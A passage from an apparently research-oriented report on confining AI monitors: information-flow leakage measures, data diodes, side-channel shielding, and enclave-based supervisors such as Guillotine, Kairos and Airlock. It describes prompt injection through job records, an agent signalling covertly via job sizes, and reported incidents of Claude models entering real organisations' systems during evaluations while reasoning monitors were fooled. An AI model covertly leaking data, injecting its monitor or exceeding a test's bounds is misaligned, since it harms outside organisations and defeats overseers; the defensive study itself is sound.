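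As stated, the condition is also too weak. The noisy display that reverses one verdict in ten has a capacity of 0.53 bits, less than the 1 bit of entropy in a yes-or-no fact whose answers are equally likely. But a rival who reads a single verdict still gets the right answer nine times in ten. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt writes that the channel must carry "almost no information" about the harmful fact, which is a safer requirement. He adds that if the sender can choose what to send, this means removing the channel rather than narrowing it.

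### Weighing bits by what they are worth

Schroeder de Witt's note makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. Its second premise most needs evidence. He cites studies in which language models converged on the same obvious choice in coordination games, but those games did not involve picking the most damaging fact in a confidential record. He says only that such findings make the premise plausible.

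The distinction between bits and harm is also older than his note, as he acknowledges. Researchers in quantitative information flow, the study of how much a system's outputs reveal about its secrets, have weighed leakage by its value to an adversary for more than a decade. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced a measure for this. Let p(x) be the probability the adversary gives to each possible secret x, and let g(w, x) be what the adversary gains by making guess w when the secret is x. The adversary's expected gain from the best guess is

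V = max over w of Σ p(x) g(w, x)

The leakage is the increase in V after the adversary sees the output. The function g can describe an adversary who wants the whole secret, part of it, or a single property of it, so it can represent the short harmful fact in Schroeder de Witt's third premise.

The Miracle Theorem connects this measure to capacity. It implies that if a system has k possible outputs, seeing one of them multiplies the adversary's expected gain by at most k, so one verdict with two possible answers can at most double the gain. This bound holds for every prior belief and every non-negative gain function g. It also holds for a strategic sender, because the choice of code cannot increase the number of possible outputs.

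Doubling an adversary's chance of guessing a secret can matter little or a great deal, depending on the secret, even when the number of bits leaked is the same. An adversary with one chance to guess a 64-bit key succeeds with probability 1 in 2⁶⁴ before seeing the verdict and at most 1 in 2⁶³ afterwards. An adversary guessing whether a training run has begun may go from 50% to certainty. The verdict is then worth 50 million dollars to that adversary if a correct guess is worth 100 million, but only 50 dollars if a correct guess is worth 100.

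*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) recommends looking at the difference between an attacker's gain before and after a leak, as well as the ratio. In its example, a system stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one user's password. The chance of guessing the entire database rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still practically zero. The chance of naming a user and correctly guessing that user's password rises from about 0.1% to 100%. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024, so the ratio gives 10 bits of leakage in each case, but only the second increase is large enough to be a concern.

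Similarly, outputs can leak different amounts of information that an average doesn't show. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) distinguishes the leakage of a particular output from the leakage an analyst expects before the system runs. The honest monitor that raises one alarm in 1,000 hours conveys about a hundredth of a bit per verdict on average, but the alarm conveys about ten bits.

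Schroeder de Witt writes that in quantitative information flow, whoever builds the model decides what the adversary values, while strategic agents can choose the most damaging fact for themselves. This overstates the difference, because the Miracle Theorem covers every permitted gain function g, and so covers whichever fact the agents choose. Alvim and colleagues allow for all these functions because a defender may not know what an adversary values now or will value later.

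The theorem doesn't cover decisions in which a wrong guess has a negative gain. For example, a government might attack a rival only if it knew that the rival was unprepared, because a mistaken attack would be disastrous. Without information, it doesn't attack and gains nothing. One bit could then raise its expected gain from zero to a large amount, which exceeds any multiple of zero. Some of the most important decisions between rival states have this form, so the strategic confinement argument is strongest for them.

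### Verdicts that leave the sender no choice

A strategic sender can choose what to reveal only if it has some choice over what it sends. Suppose both sides have fixed the records and the rule in advance, and the data centre can recompute each verdict before the display shows it. If the monitor then reports "alarm" for a job of 80 chips under a limit of 100, the data centre can detect the error. Only one verdict is acceptable, as with a bill under masking, so the monitor cannot pass information through its choice of verdict. Schroeder de Witt's argument does not cover this case, because it assumes that the customer cannot check the bill exactly.

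The rule has to be exact enough that two honest computations of the verdict always agree, which is easy for a limit on chips and difficult for a language model's output. If the data centre recomputes the verdict only after its release, it can detect a leak but not prevent it. If it can block a verdict before its release, it may also suppress a true alarm, so the inspector has to be able to see that the data centre has objected.

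Restricting the form of messages gives much of the same protection when nobody can recompute them. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, found that AI agents can pass on private information in messages that look normal to an auditor while still doing their task. They tested a defence on an agent that reads incident reports and sends each to one of 16 destinations. A trusted program replaced each of the agent's messages with only the destination's name, or with a rejection if the message named no destination. The receiver's decisions did not change. The researchers proved that if a private yes-or-no fact is evenly split among the reports for each destination, the remaining leakage per message, in bits, is at most twice the share of reports sent to the wrong place. With 1.4% of reports misdirected, the limit is 0.028 bits. It holds for any sender,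 even one that shares a secret key with the receiver, so an agent can leak more only by misdirecting more reports.

Neither method limits what the correct answer reveals. If the parties set the limit just below the number of chips a company needs for its next large model, the inspector can infer from a correct "alarm" that the training run has begun. The watched system can also act as the sender. If the limit is 100 chips, an AI agent that schedules a data centre's jobs could start a job on 101 chips to send a 1 and keep to 100 to send a 0. Recomputing the verdicts would not expose the signal, because they would all be correct.

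## One-way links and physical separation

The limit of 24 bits a day on the toy monitor's display holds only if no information leaves the monitor by another route. An ordinary network connection would be such a route, because it carries signals both ways even when the monitor only needs to receive. Designers can replace it with a data diode, a link whose hardware lets signals travel in only one direction.

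### How a data diode works

An ordinary optical network port contains a transmitter, which turns electrical signals into light, and a receiver, which turns light back into electrical signals. A data diode leaves out half of these parts:

1. The sending end has a transmitter but no receiver.
2. A single optical fibre carries the light.
3. The receiving end has a receiver but no transmitter.

The fibre can carry light in both directions, so the link is one-way only because the receiving end has no transmitter and the sending end has no receiver. Either omission alone would prevent a reply. With both, anyone who wanted a return path would have to hide the missing part at each end.

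Arbit's *Data Diode* (2026), a manufacturer's data sheet, describes a receiving module of this kind. The module has no optical transmitter. It also has no firmware, so an attacker has no software to alter. BAE Systems sells a one-way repeater that sits between two fibres and retransmits at its output whatever light arrives at its input. Its models carry from 100 megabits to 10 gigabits per second.

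One early one-way link came from arms control. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure*, Curt Nilsen, a manager there, wanted to make unclassified monitoring data available to users of both classified and unclassified computers, so he used a light-emitting diode facing a photodetector. In *Building and Breaking the Protection Provided by an Optical Data Diode*, the blogger mitcdh traces the modern fibre version to two reports that Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation published in 1999.

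An optical isolator can add protection in the middle of the fibre. It passes light in one direction and blocks most of the light coming back. In the usual design, a magnetised crystal turns the light's polarisation by 45 degrees on the way through. Returning light turns another 45 degrees in the same sense, so it reaches the entrance filter at right angles and the filter blocks it. A typical isolator weakens returning light about a thousandfold. This helps against reflections or a hidden transmitter, but a sensitive detector might still read what gets through, so an isolator is no substitute for leaving the transmitter out. (Engineers also use the name for a light source and detector in one package, which is closer to Nilsen's device.)

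### The price of getting no reply

Most network protocols rely on acknowledgements. The receiver confirms each message, and the sender repeats any message that goes unconfirmed. Across a data diode the sender never learns whether a message arrived, so it can only send everything several times. Suppose a data centre sends a monitor 10,000 job records a day, and each transmission has an independent 1% chance of getting lost:

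| Copies of each record | Chance of losing a given record | Records lost per day, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

Sending three copies of each of 10,000 records takes 30,000 transmissions, whereas about 10,100 would deliver every record if the monitor could send acknowledgements. Real losses are also seldom independent. If the monitor's computer is down for an hour, it loses any record whose three copies were all sent within that hour. The sender therefore has to spread the copies out, and some records reach the monitor late. Numbering the records lets the monitor detect a gap, but it cannot request the missing record over a one-way link.

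Acknowledgements would solve this problem, but they open a timing channel, because the receiver can confirm a message at once to send a 0 or late to send a 1. In *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*, Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues built a gateway that let only acknowledgements through from the secret side. They estimated from experiments that the timing channel could carry about 33 bits per second, enough to leak a 64-bit key in two seconds.

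Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, proposed a compromise at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Their Pump is a trusted device between a less secret sender and a more secret receiver:

1. The sender passes a message to the Pump, which stores it in a buffer.
2. The Pump delivers the message to the receiver, and repeats it until the receiver confirms it.
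3. The Pump sends its own acknowledgement to the sender, after a random delay whose average follows the receiver's recent average speed.

The receiver therefore no longer decides exactly when each acknowledgement reaches the sender. The average delay has to follow the receiver's speed because a faster Pump would fill its buffer. The sender would then have to wait for the receiver to free a space, and the receiver would again control the timing precisely. A slower Pump would waste capacity. Kang and Moskowitz also chose a random delay with no upper limit. If the random delay were limited to one second, for example, a receiver could send an unmistakable signal by causing a longer one.

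If t is the shortest time in which the sender can get an acknowledgement, an unprotected link leaks at most 1/t bits per unit of time. For a Pump whose buffer holds n messages, Kang and Moskowitz put the limit at 1/(n × t). If t is one millisecond and the buffer holds 100 messages, the Pump lowers the limit from 1,000 bits per second to 10.

They reached the lower figure by examining three ways of exploiting the Pump. Ogurtsov and colleagues objected that somebody might find a fourth, and proposed a Quantized Pump. In this design, the secret side sends the other side only one message every T seconds, an instruction to speed up or slow down by a fixed step. This channel carries exactly 1/T bits per second, as long as the two sides do not also affect each other through a shared processor or buffer. In their example, a link carrying up to 100 kilobytes per second leaks 0.1 bits per second and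 needs a buffer of at most 5.5 megabytes.

The Naval Research Laboratory built the Pump, though Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck report difficulties with manufacturing and certification in their history of the project. A monitor that reads a few thousand short records a day hardly needs a Pump, since sending each record three times adds little traffic. Choosing between a Pump and repeated sending is harder when the monitor reads all of a data centre's traffic, because tripling that traffic would be expensive.

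### What each direction protects

Whether a diode prevents leaks or commands depends on which way it points:

| Link to the monitor | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Inward only | Leaks through the link | Incoming content that acts as a command |
| Outward only | Commands through the link | Leaks of anything the monitor knows |
| Two-way | Neither | Both |

An inward link suits an organisation that mainly wants to keep secrets. Stevens, in *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, describes a classified network that receives data directly from a less secure source and cannot send anything back. An outward link suits a power station that reports its readings to head office but must not let anyone there, or an intruder in head office's network, operate the turbines.

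A monitor needs an inward link to read the job records and an outward link to report its verdict. A camera or another sensor would also be an inward link, because the data centre could send the monitor a message by, for example, putting a sign in front of the camera.

Suppose one diode leads from the data centre to the monitor and another from the monitor to the inspector's display. The monitor cannot send anything back to the data centre, nor can the inspector send anything to the monitor. But a job record containing "limit 500" still arrives through the inward diode, and a language model may still follow it. The outward diode does not restrict what the monitor sends. At one gigabit per second, it could carry 86 trillion bits a day.

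The outward link therefore needs a gate that accepts only "clear" or "alarm" and releases one verdict every hour, on the hour, which cuts the 86 trillion bits a day to 24. The gate has to be a separate component between the monitor and the diode. If it were a program on the monitor's computer, someone who took over that computer could switch it off.

New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, notes in its security manual that diodes force incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths, which makes it much harder to use the same path to attack a system and take information out. An attacker with a helper at each end of the monitor could still send orders in through the job records and get answers out through the display. The gate limits these answers to one bit an hour but does not stop them.

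The principal also needs a way to change the limit, and can send a signed change through a third diode to a small component that checks the signatures, stores the limit and passes it to the monitor over another one-way link. This arrangement physically separates the limit from the job records, as capabilities do in software. However, the principal gets no confirmation that the change arrived. The display could show the current limit beside the verdict, if the parties count that as an agreed disclosure.

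The idea of a different rule for each direction is old. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) describes the ACCAT Guard, a military system that passed messages between a more secret and a less secret network. Messages passed freely up to the more secret network, but a human officer had to read every message going down and decide whether to release it. The Guard was built on a security kernel that allowed only upward flow, so every downward message needed a trusted program to bypass that rule. Verifying those programs took far more effort than planned.

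### A strong claim about inward links

Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) claim in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* that an inward link can make remote attacks on an AI system impossible. Their system is a terminal with no network connection that runs an AI model in a place such as a clinic. It receives encrypted data by satellite broadcast or through a data diode. A patient's phone supplies the decryption key as an optical code, which the terminal's camera reads. The terminal then shows its results on its screen as another code.

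Srinivasan and Vasu distinguish two adversaries. The remote adversary may have the resources of a state, control any network connected to the clinic and run computers inside the networks of the clinic's suppliers, but cannot come near the terminal. The physical adversary can also visit the site, plug in devices or aim a radio transmitter at the antenna. Anyone who transmits to the antenna counts as physical, even from a long distance.

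The claim is that a remote adversary cannot get into the terminal, so only a physical adversary remains. According to the proof, using any of the terminal's inputs (broadcast receiver, USB ports, camera and microphone) requires either presence at the site or a radio transmitter. The proof assumes honest hardware, sound cryptography, a guarded site and a signature check on all incoming data before the terminal processes any of it.

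The signature check matters most because, as Srinivasan and Vasu acknowledge, a hostile broadcast could otherwise exploit a flaw in the decoding software or replace the model's weights. They class theft of the signing key as a supply-chain threat, not a remote attack. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of the remote adversary, who may already control suppliers' computers. Someone who broke into the computer that signs updates could send the terminal a malicious update through the proper channel.

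Signatures protect a monitor even less, because they prove only where a record came from. If the data centre itself writes "limit 500" into a job record and signs it, the signature is valid. The claim also barely covers leaks. A hijacked terminal could leak secrets by hiding them in the code it displays, because the phone that reads its screen has a network connection.

The design allows three grades of enforcement for the one-way link:

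| Enforcement | Example | Can software restore the return path? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hardware | A satellite receiver with no transmitting circuits | No |
| Certified diode | A one-way device between two networks | No, at the diode |
| Software policy | An ordinary network card, with outgoing traffic blocked by the operating system and a firewall | Yes, if the policy fails |

Srinivasan and Vasu write that their argument holds for all three grades, provided any software policy works correctly. But one of their main theorems, that attackers cannot move through the clinic's network to the terminal, requires a terminal with no network interface. Under a software policy the terminal still has an ordinary network card, so the theorem does not apply. Srinivasan has a commercial interest in the design, since he works for 6Hats AI Labs and a provisional patent application covers parts of the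 design.

Certification also calls for some caution. Arbit advertises a certificate from Germany's information security agency at EAL7+, above the top standard level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. *vCDS*, by Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues, cites criticism that such evaluations test a product's paperwork rather than the product. Rival states would probably want to open the device themselves, which is practical because a diode has few parts.

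### Separate machines, or one machine that imitates them

The monitor, the signature checker and the gate could each have their own computer, connected by one-way links. Rushby recommended this kind of structure in 1981. In one of his examples, each user has a private machine with a single line to a shared file server. Only the file server has to enforce the secrecy rules, because the users' machines have no other connection.

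Rushby's encryption device works the same way. The red side, the black side, the encryption unit and a "censor" each have their own box. The censor sits on the bypass that carries addresses around the encryption unit, and it checks that whatever passes looks like a proper address rather than part of a message. Rushby considered the software on the red side too large and complex to verify, but this layout makes verifying it unnecessary because the censor is the only software security depends on. The censor limits the bypass much as the gate limits the monitor's outward link.

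Separate machines cost more and take up more space, so Rushby also proposed a separation kernel, a small operating system core that imitates them on one processor. Each program should run exactly as it would on a machine of its own, and the programs can communicate only through channels the designer has provided. The kernel does not track which data are secret. The censor and similar components still do that, as they would on separate machines.

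The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, had already built such a kernel for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It took up only about 5,000 words of memory. Each program had a fixed part of the memory and its own devices, and the kernel did little more than pass on interrupts and switch between programs.

Rushby suggested proving that a kernel has no hidden channels by cutting the permitted ones. Suppose programs A and B communicate through a shared memory area X. The analyst replaces X with two separate areas, X1 for A and X2 for B. If the analyst can then prove that A and B are completely isolated, X must have been the only channel between them. This is easier than proving directly that a system has one channel and no others.

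The imitation is less complete in timing. In the British kernel, each program kept the processor until it chose to give it up, so it could signal to the others by making them wait, as in Kemmerer's example of two processes sharing a processor. Rushby's conditions for separation cover what each program's apparent machine does, not how long it takes. More than thirty years later, the seL4 proof also left out timing. Programs on separate machines do not compete for a processor, a cache or memory, so they do not have these timing channels.

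The case for one machine is mainly practical. Daughety and colleagues describe a common military arrangement as a "swivel-chair setup", in which an operator turns between workstations that each handle a different level of secrecy. Such systems need a secure building and do not work in a cloud. Their design therefore puts both sides on one computer, separated by seL4. A monitor can combine the two approaches. The signature checker and the gate need very little computing power, so giving each its own simple processor adds almost nothing to the cost of the computer that runs the language model.

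### What gets out of a sealed machine

Machines with no cable between them still share a room, a power supply and often a cooling system. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the ways data could bypass a data centre's monitored cables and proposes a defence against each. It assumes that the prover may have hidden hardware inside the servers but will cheat only if the risk of detection is low.

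| Channel | Rate | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 100,000 bits per second through 15 cm of concrete, using ordinary memory chips | Sheet-metal enclosure, jammer, listening antenna |
| Power cables | 1,000 bits per second by software alone, millions with a hidden modem | Filters and added noise |
| Sound in air | 180,000 bits per second at 6 metres | The same enclosure, metal sheets between racks |
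| Sound in solids | 17 million bits per second through 6 cm of steel | Air gaps between racks, vibration-damping mounts |
| Cooling water | Probably hundreds of thousands of bits per second, as an electrical signal | Electrical grounding, a tank into which the water falls through air |
| People | As much as a memory stick holds | Guards, cameras, surprise inspections |

Heat and magnetic fields also get out, but they change too slowly to carry much information. One magnetic signal carried 40 bits per second through a metal enclosure. MIRI leaves such channels open because it tolerates a total leak of a few thousand bits per second, which makes the defences much cheaper.

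The calculation uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the capacity of a noisy channel:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the available range of frequencies, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. To limit a one-gigahertz-wide radio channel to 1,000 bits per second, the defenders have to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. The enclosure weakens the signal and the jammer adds noise. The inspectors can still listen with their own antenna, either by subtracting the noise they know they are producing or by switching the jammer off for brief moments that the prover cannot predict.

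Power cables are harder to protect, because a filter has to let the mains current through and usually lets through signals at nearby frequencies too. By MIRI's figures, a unit of eight server racks with 64 power cables could still leak between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second after filtering. Adding noise would reduce the leakage to tens of bits per second per cable. At 50 bits per second each, the 64 cables would leak 3,200 bits per second, a large part of the total that MIRI tolerates.

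The prover can also hide signals in the monitored fibres, for example by adding a colour of light that the monitoring equipment does not detect. The inspectors can prevent this by ending the prover's fibre at their own receiver, converting the signal to electricity and sending it on with their own transmitter. No light from the prover's equipment then leaves the enclosure.

For hidden hardware, MIRI relies partly on inspecting randomly chosen racks. If a share p of the racks contains such hardware and inspectors always recognise it, checking n racks finds at least one with probability

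P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one rack in ten is suspect, taking apart ten racks gives a 65% chance of finding a suspect one, and a 95% chance requires taking apart 29. At MIRI's assumed price of $4 million per rack, destroying ten costs $40 million, so inspectors could do this only rarely.

The other equipment would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 per eight-rack unit, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. This estimate covers parts but not guards or inspections, and the bulk price of power filters is especially uncertain. The study was a three-week literature survey. Nobody has built the design, and MIRI recommends that the parties to an agreement build a prototype and attack it before relying on the design.

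The tolerated leak suits MIRI's purpose, which is to stop a data centre from secretly training or running models with outside help. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. But the same rate allows 432 million bits a day, 18 million times what the hourly display can carry, and a 64-bit key would leak in about a hundredth of a second. Enclosures built to this standard would not protect a monitor's short secrets. The monitor would need better shielding of its own, which costs less for one small computer than for eight racks.

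### Isolation that nobody had checked

All of these defences can fail if somebody leaves a connection open by mistake. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a failure in tests of Claude models by their developer, Anthropic. The models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, they had access without either company knowing.

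Anthropic began checking test runs in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. In 141,006 runs, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. By the time of its report, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

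The first search missed some of the runs that had internet access. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, about six months before anyone discovered the open connection. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier explanation that the models had simply believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and concluded that they had disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

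Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision. It has also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. This block is still a software policy in Srinivasan and Vasu's terms, so it too needs regular checks. OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, which checking the configuration alone might not have revealed.

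The incidents also show why such a check should not depend on reading what the model writes. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A technician can instead try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, and the model cannot influence the result. Inspectors can similarly test a data diode by measuring whether any light comes back along the fibre, and they can open the receiving end to confirm that it has no transmitter. They would have to repeat both checks whenever someone serviced the equipment.

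## Monitors separated by processor design and attested hardware

A customer who rents cloud computers cannot open them to look for a hidden transmitter. A monitor behind a data diode receives only what the data centre sends, and cannot pause an AI model and search its memory. To avoid these limits, designers put the monitor on the same computer as the watched system, or on a computer that somebody else owns, and rely on the processor to keep it separate. Rushby's separation kernel did this with software on an ordinary processor. Newer designs use special circuits or firmware, and some let an outsider check remotely which software is running.

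### Separate cores with a shared mailbox

On an ordinary processor, a program and its supervisor share cores and caches, which creates timing channels between them. *Guillotine* proposes a processor with two sets of cores, one for the AI model and one for the supervising software, each with its own memory and caches. No wire leads from the model's cores to the supervisor's memory, but a private bus lets the supervisor read and change the model's memory while the model's cores are halted. The supervisor can also run the model one instruction at a time, clear its caches, cut its power, or lock its memory so that the model cannot write new executable code.

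When the supervisor reads the model's memory over this bus, nothing has to flow back. But the model also needs files, network connections and graphics processors, and it has no direct access to any of them. It obtains them through a region of memory that both sides share:

1. The model writes a request into the shared region and sends an interrupt to one of the supervisor's cores.
2. The supervisor examines the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the device itself.
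3. The supervisor writes the result into the shared region and sends an interrupt back.

The model needs a capability for each device, as in Hardy's solution to the compiler problem. The shared region still carries information both ways, through requests to the supervisor and results sent back. The time each reply takes also carries information to the model, because the model's cores have a timer. If the model can tell eight delays apart and makes 100 requests a second, it can learn up to 100 × log₂ 8 = 300 bits per second about what the supervisor is doing. Guillotine is partly meant to keep the model from finding out how its supervisor works.

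The supervisor limits the channel by reading every request and choosing what to write in reply. The hardware limits it further by restricting how often the model can interrupt the supervisor. The designers added that restriction to prevent too many interrupts from disabling the supervisor, but it also limits the rate of timing signals. Sending replies on a fixed schedule, like the hourly verdict, would remove the timing signal but would slow every operation the model runs on a graphics processor.

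The model may still be able to influence the supervisor's judgement, even though the two run on separate cores. A "misbehavior detector" decides whether the model is doing something malicious, and Guillotine treats this detector as a black box and assumes it works correctly. If the detector is a language model, it is vulnerable to prompt injection through the watched model's memory.

The other trusted parts are the processor, the supervising software and a set of physical switches that can disconnect the machine or destroy it. The seven administrators are only partly trusted. Five must agree to loosen the model's restrictions, but three can tighten them. An AI that deceived four administrators therefore could not free itself, although three dishonest administrators could shut it down. The supervising software can tighten restrictions on its own but cannot loosen them.

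Guillotine is a design for protecting a monitor from the AI it watches. It offers no protection from the monitor itself, which can read all of the model's memory and may report what it finds to its operators. Nobody has built the processor, so its speed and how much information it actually leaks are unknown.

### Holding an action until its consequences are visible

*Kairos*, a design from October 2026, works on existing processors. It runs an AI agent in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and places the monitor outside it. The monitor sees the same kinds of file and network operations whether the agent calls a tool, types a command, or writes and runs a script.

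Suppose a programmer asks the agent to set up a software project, and a guide on the web tells the agent to install a script that runs whenever somebody saves a new version of the code. Such scripts are common, so a monitor that has to decide immediately may block legitimate work or let an attack through. Kairos can postpone the decision by writing the script to a copy of the files that only the agent sees, while the agent continues working. When the agent saves a version, the script runs and tries to send the programmer's private key to a stranger. The monitor blocks this and then discards the script.

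Kairos offers three guarantees:

1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

The monitor holds a network request that changes something by giving the agent a stand-in reply and sending the real request later. It has to decide immediately whether to allow a request that fetches a page, because the agent needs the contents.

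The guarantees hold even for a fully hostile agent, under three assumptions. The monitored channels must be the only ways data can leave, the host computer and the monitor must work correctly, and the company that provides the AI model must not collude with the attacker. The third is needed because most agents send everything they read to a model on the provider's servers. Kairos records this traffic but always lets it through. The principal would have to either count it as an agreed disclosure or remove the need for the assumption by running the model inside the virtual machine.

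The design does not address covert channels or escapes from the virtual machine, so its third guarantee is narrower than the no-leak condition. The guarantee covers effects rather than information, and an agent could still send a secret through the timing of requests that the monitor approves.

A written policy decides most cases. It labels data by how trustworthy and how secret they are, much as Denning's and Biba's models do. It releases an effect if trusted sources determined the effect's target and that target may receive the data. It refers doubtful cases to an "oracle", which can be a person but was a second language model in the tests. Attackers may fool the oracle, since it has to read untrusted text. The damage is limited because the oracle can release only what the policy has referred to it and cannot overrule a refusal.

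The researchers tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection attacks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

When the monitor refused every doubtful case instead of asking the oracle, the attack success rate hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. The policy therefore provides most of the security, while the oracle lets the agent complete more tasks. Consulting the oracle modestly increased the text the models processed, by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack. On more open-ended tasks, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 55.5% to 37.1%.

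In another test, an attacker rewrote each planted text over six rounds and succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, and one who could practise against the oracle would probably do better. Tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a document are most at risk, because the oracle may then treat the attacker's instructions as the user's.

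These tests measure the monitor's decisions, not the strength of the boundary around the agent. AgentDojo's email accounts and bank transfers are simulated in a program's memory, with no real files or network, so the researchers connected them to the monitor through an adapter. They also measured the delay added by the real boundary, which was about 1.9 milliseconds for a file operation and 1.2 milliseconds for a network request. Whether an agent can break out depends on the virtual machine software, which they took as given.

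Like Guillotine, Kairos protects the monitor from the AI but not from the machine's owner. The monitor decrypts the agent's network traffic and keeps a full record of its actions, and whoever controls the host could read that record or alter the policy.

### Taking the host out of the trusted parts

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026) addresses the problem of a dishonest host. (The system is unrelated to the sandbox of the same name in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*.) It uses confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from the host's operating system. Such a protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Cloud companies sell them to customers who want to keep their data hidden from the provider.

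Airlock uses two of these machines. One contains the agent and its tools, and the other contains the supervisor, the rules, the user's passwords and the log. The agent's machine has no disk or network connection of its own. It sends file and network requests through a block of memory that only the two machines can access, and the supervisor carries out those that the rules allow. The supervisor opens every connection between the machines and accepts none from the agent's, so the agent can send it requests but cannot reach the interface through which the user sets the rules.

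A user at a distance needs evidence that the cloud company has really set up the machines this way. Attestation supplies it, in the form of a signed statement from the hardware. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the usual procedure:

1. The chip maker gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate for it.
2. When a confidential machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
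3. The user sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old statement.
4. The chip returns the measurement and the random number, signed with a key that its secret key vouches for.
5. The user checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with that of the software they expect.

In Airlock, each machine also has a policy that identifies the other by its measurement. The firmware connects them only if the two policies agree, and nobody can change a policy afterwards. The supervisor's signed statement covers the policies too, so the user can check that the agent's machine shares memory only with the right supervisor.

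The protection that remains after an attack depends on which machine the attacker controls:

| Protection | Attacker controls the agent's machine | Attacker also controls the supervisor's machine |
|---|---|---|
| File and network rules | Still apply | Lost |
| Passwords and access keys | Still out of reach | Lost |
| Log | Complete and still growing | Earlier entries survive, new ones are unreliable |

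The passwords are safe in the first case because the agent receives only dummies, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in requests to approved websites. The earlier log entries survive in the second case because the supervisor sends them to an outside ledger that accepts additions but no changes. The supervisor does not open a new encrypted web connection until the ledger has confirmed the entry. It does not wait for confirmation when it records file accesses and some other operations, so an attacker could suppress the last few seconds of those records.

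Some leaks remain. The agent's machine must occasionally hand control to the host, for example when it looks up the settings of a simulated device. An agent colluding with the host could encode data in the values or timing of these lookups. The two could also signal through shared parts of the processor, which Guillotine would avoid by giving the model its own cores. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and the misuse of services that the rules allow the agent to contact.

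No processor with the required Arm technology was on sale when the researchers tested the system, so they used a small development board that imitates the technology in software. They ran 12 tasks six times each. The average time rose 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, and adding the outside ledger raised it to 95.0 seconds. The increase was small because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the AI model. Work on the machine itself took 33% longer, and large transfers between the two machines ran at less than half the normal speed. These figures are only a rough guide to performance on real hardware, and the researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

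### A monitor that its operator cannot redirect

In Airlock, the user who sets the rules also owns the data. The problem is harder when an AI company monitors its customers' conversations. The company has good reason to look for attempts to make biological weapons, but someone could make the same software search for political opinions by changing a sentence in its instructions, without the customer knowing. Some customers therefore insist on zero data retention, where the company deletes each conversation immediately. The company can then check only one request at a time, so it misses dangerous projects split into harmless-looking steps.

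*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026) proposes to confine the monitor against its own operator. The company and the customer both sign a Plan, which states what the monitor may look for and what it may report. An enclave runs an open-source language model according to this Plan, and a change to the scope needs new signatures from both. *Auditor in a box* gives the procedure in more detail:

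1. The enclave creates a pair of keys. It publishes the key for encrypting data, together with its attestation, and keeps the key for decrypting them.
2. The company encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores only the encrypted version.
3. To run a check, the company gives the enclave the signed Plan, the encrypted conversations and its question.
4. The enclave tests whether the question falls within the Plan, and rejects it if not.
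5. If the question passes, the language model answers it, and ordinary code releases the answer only in the agreed form.

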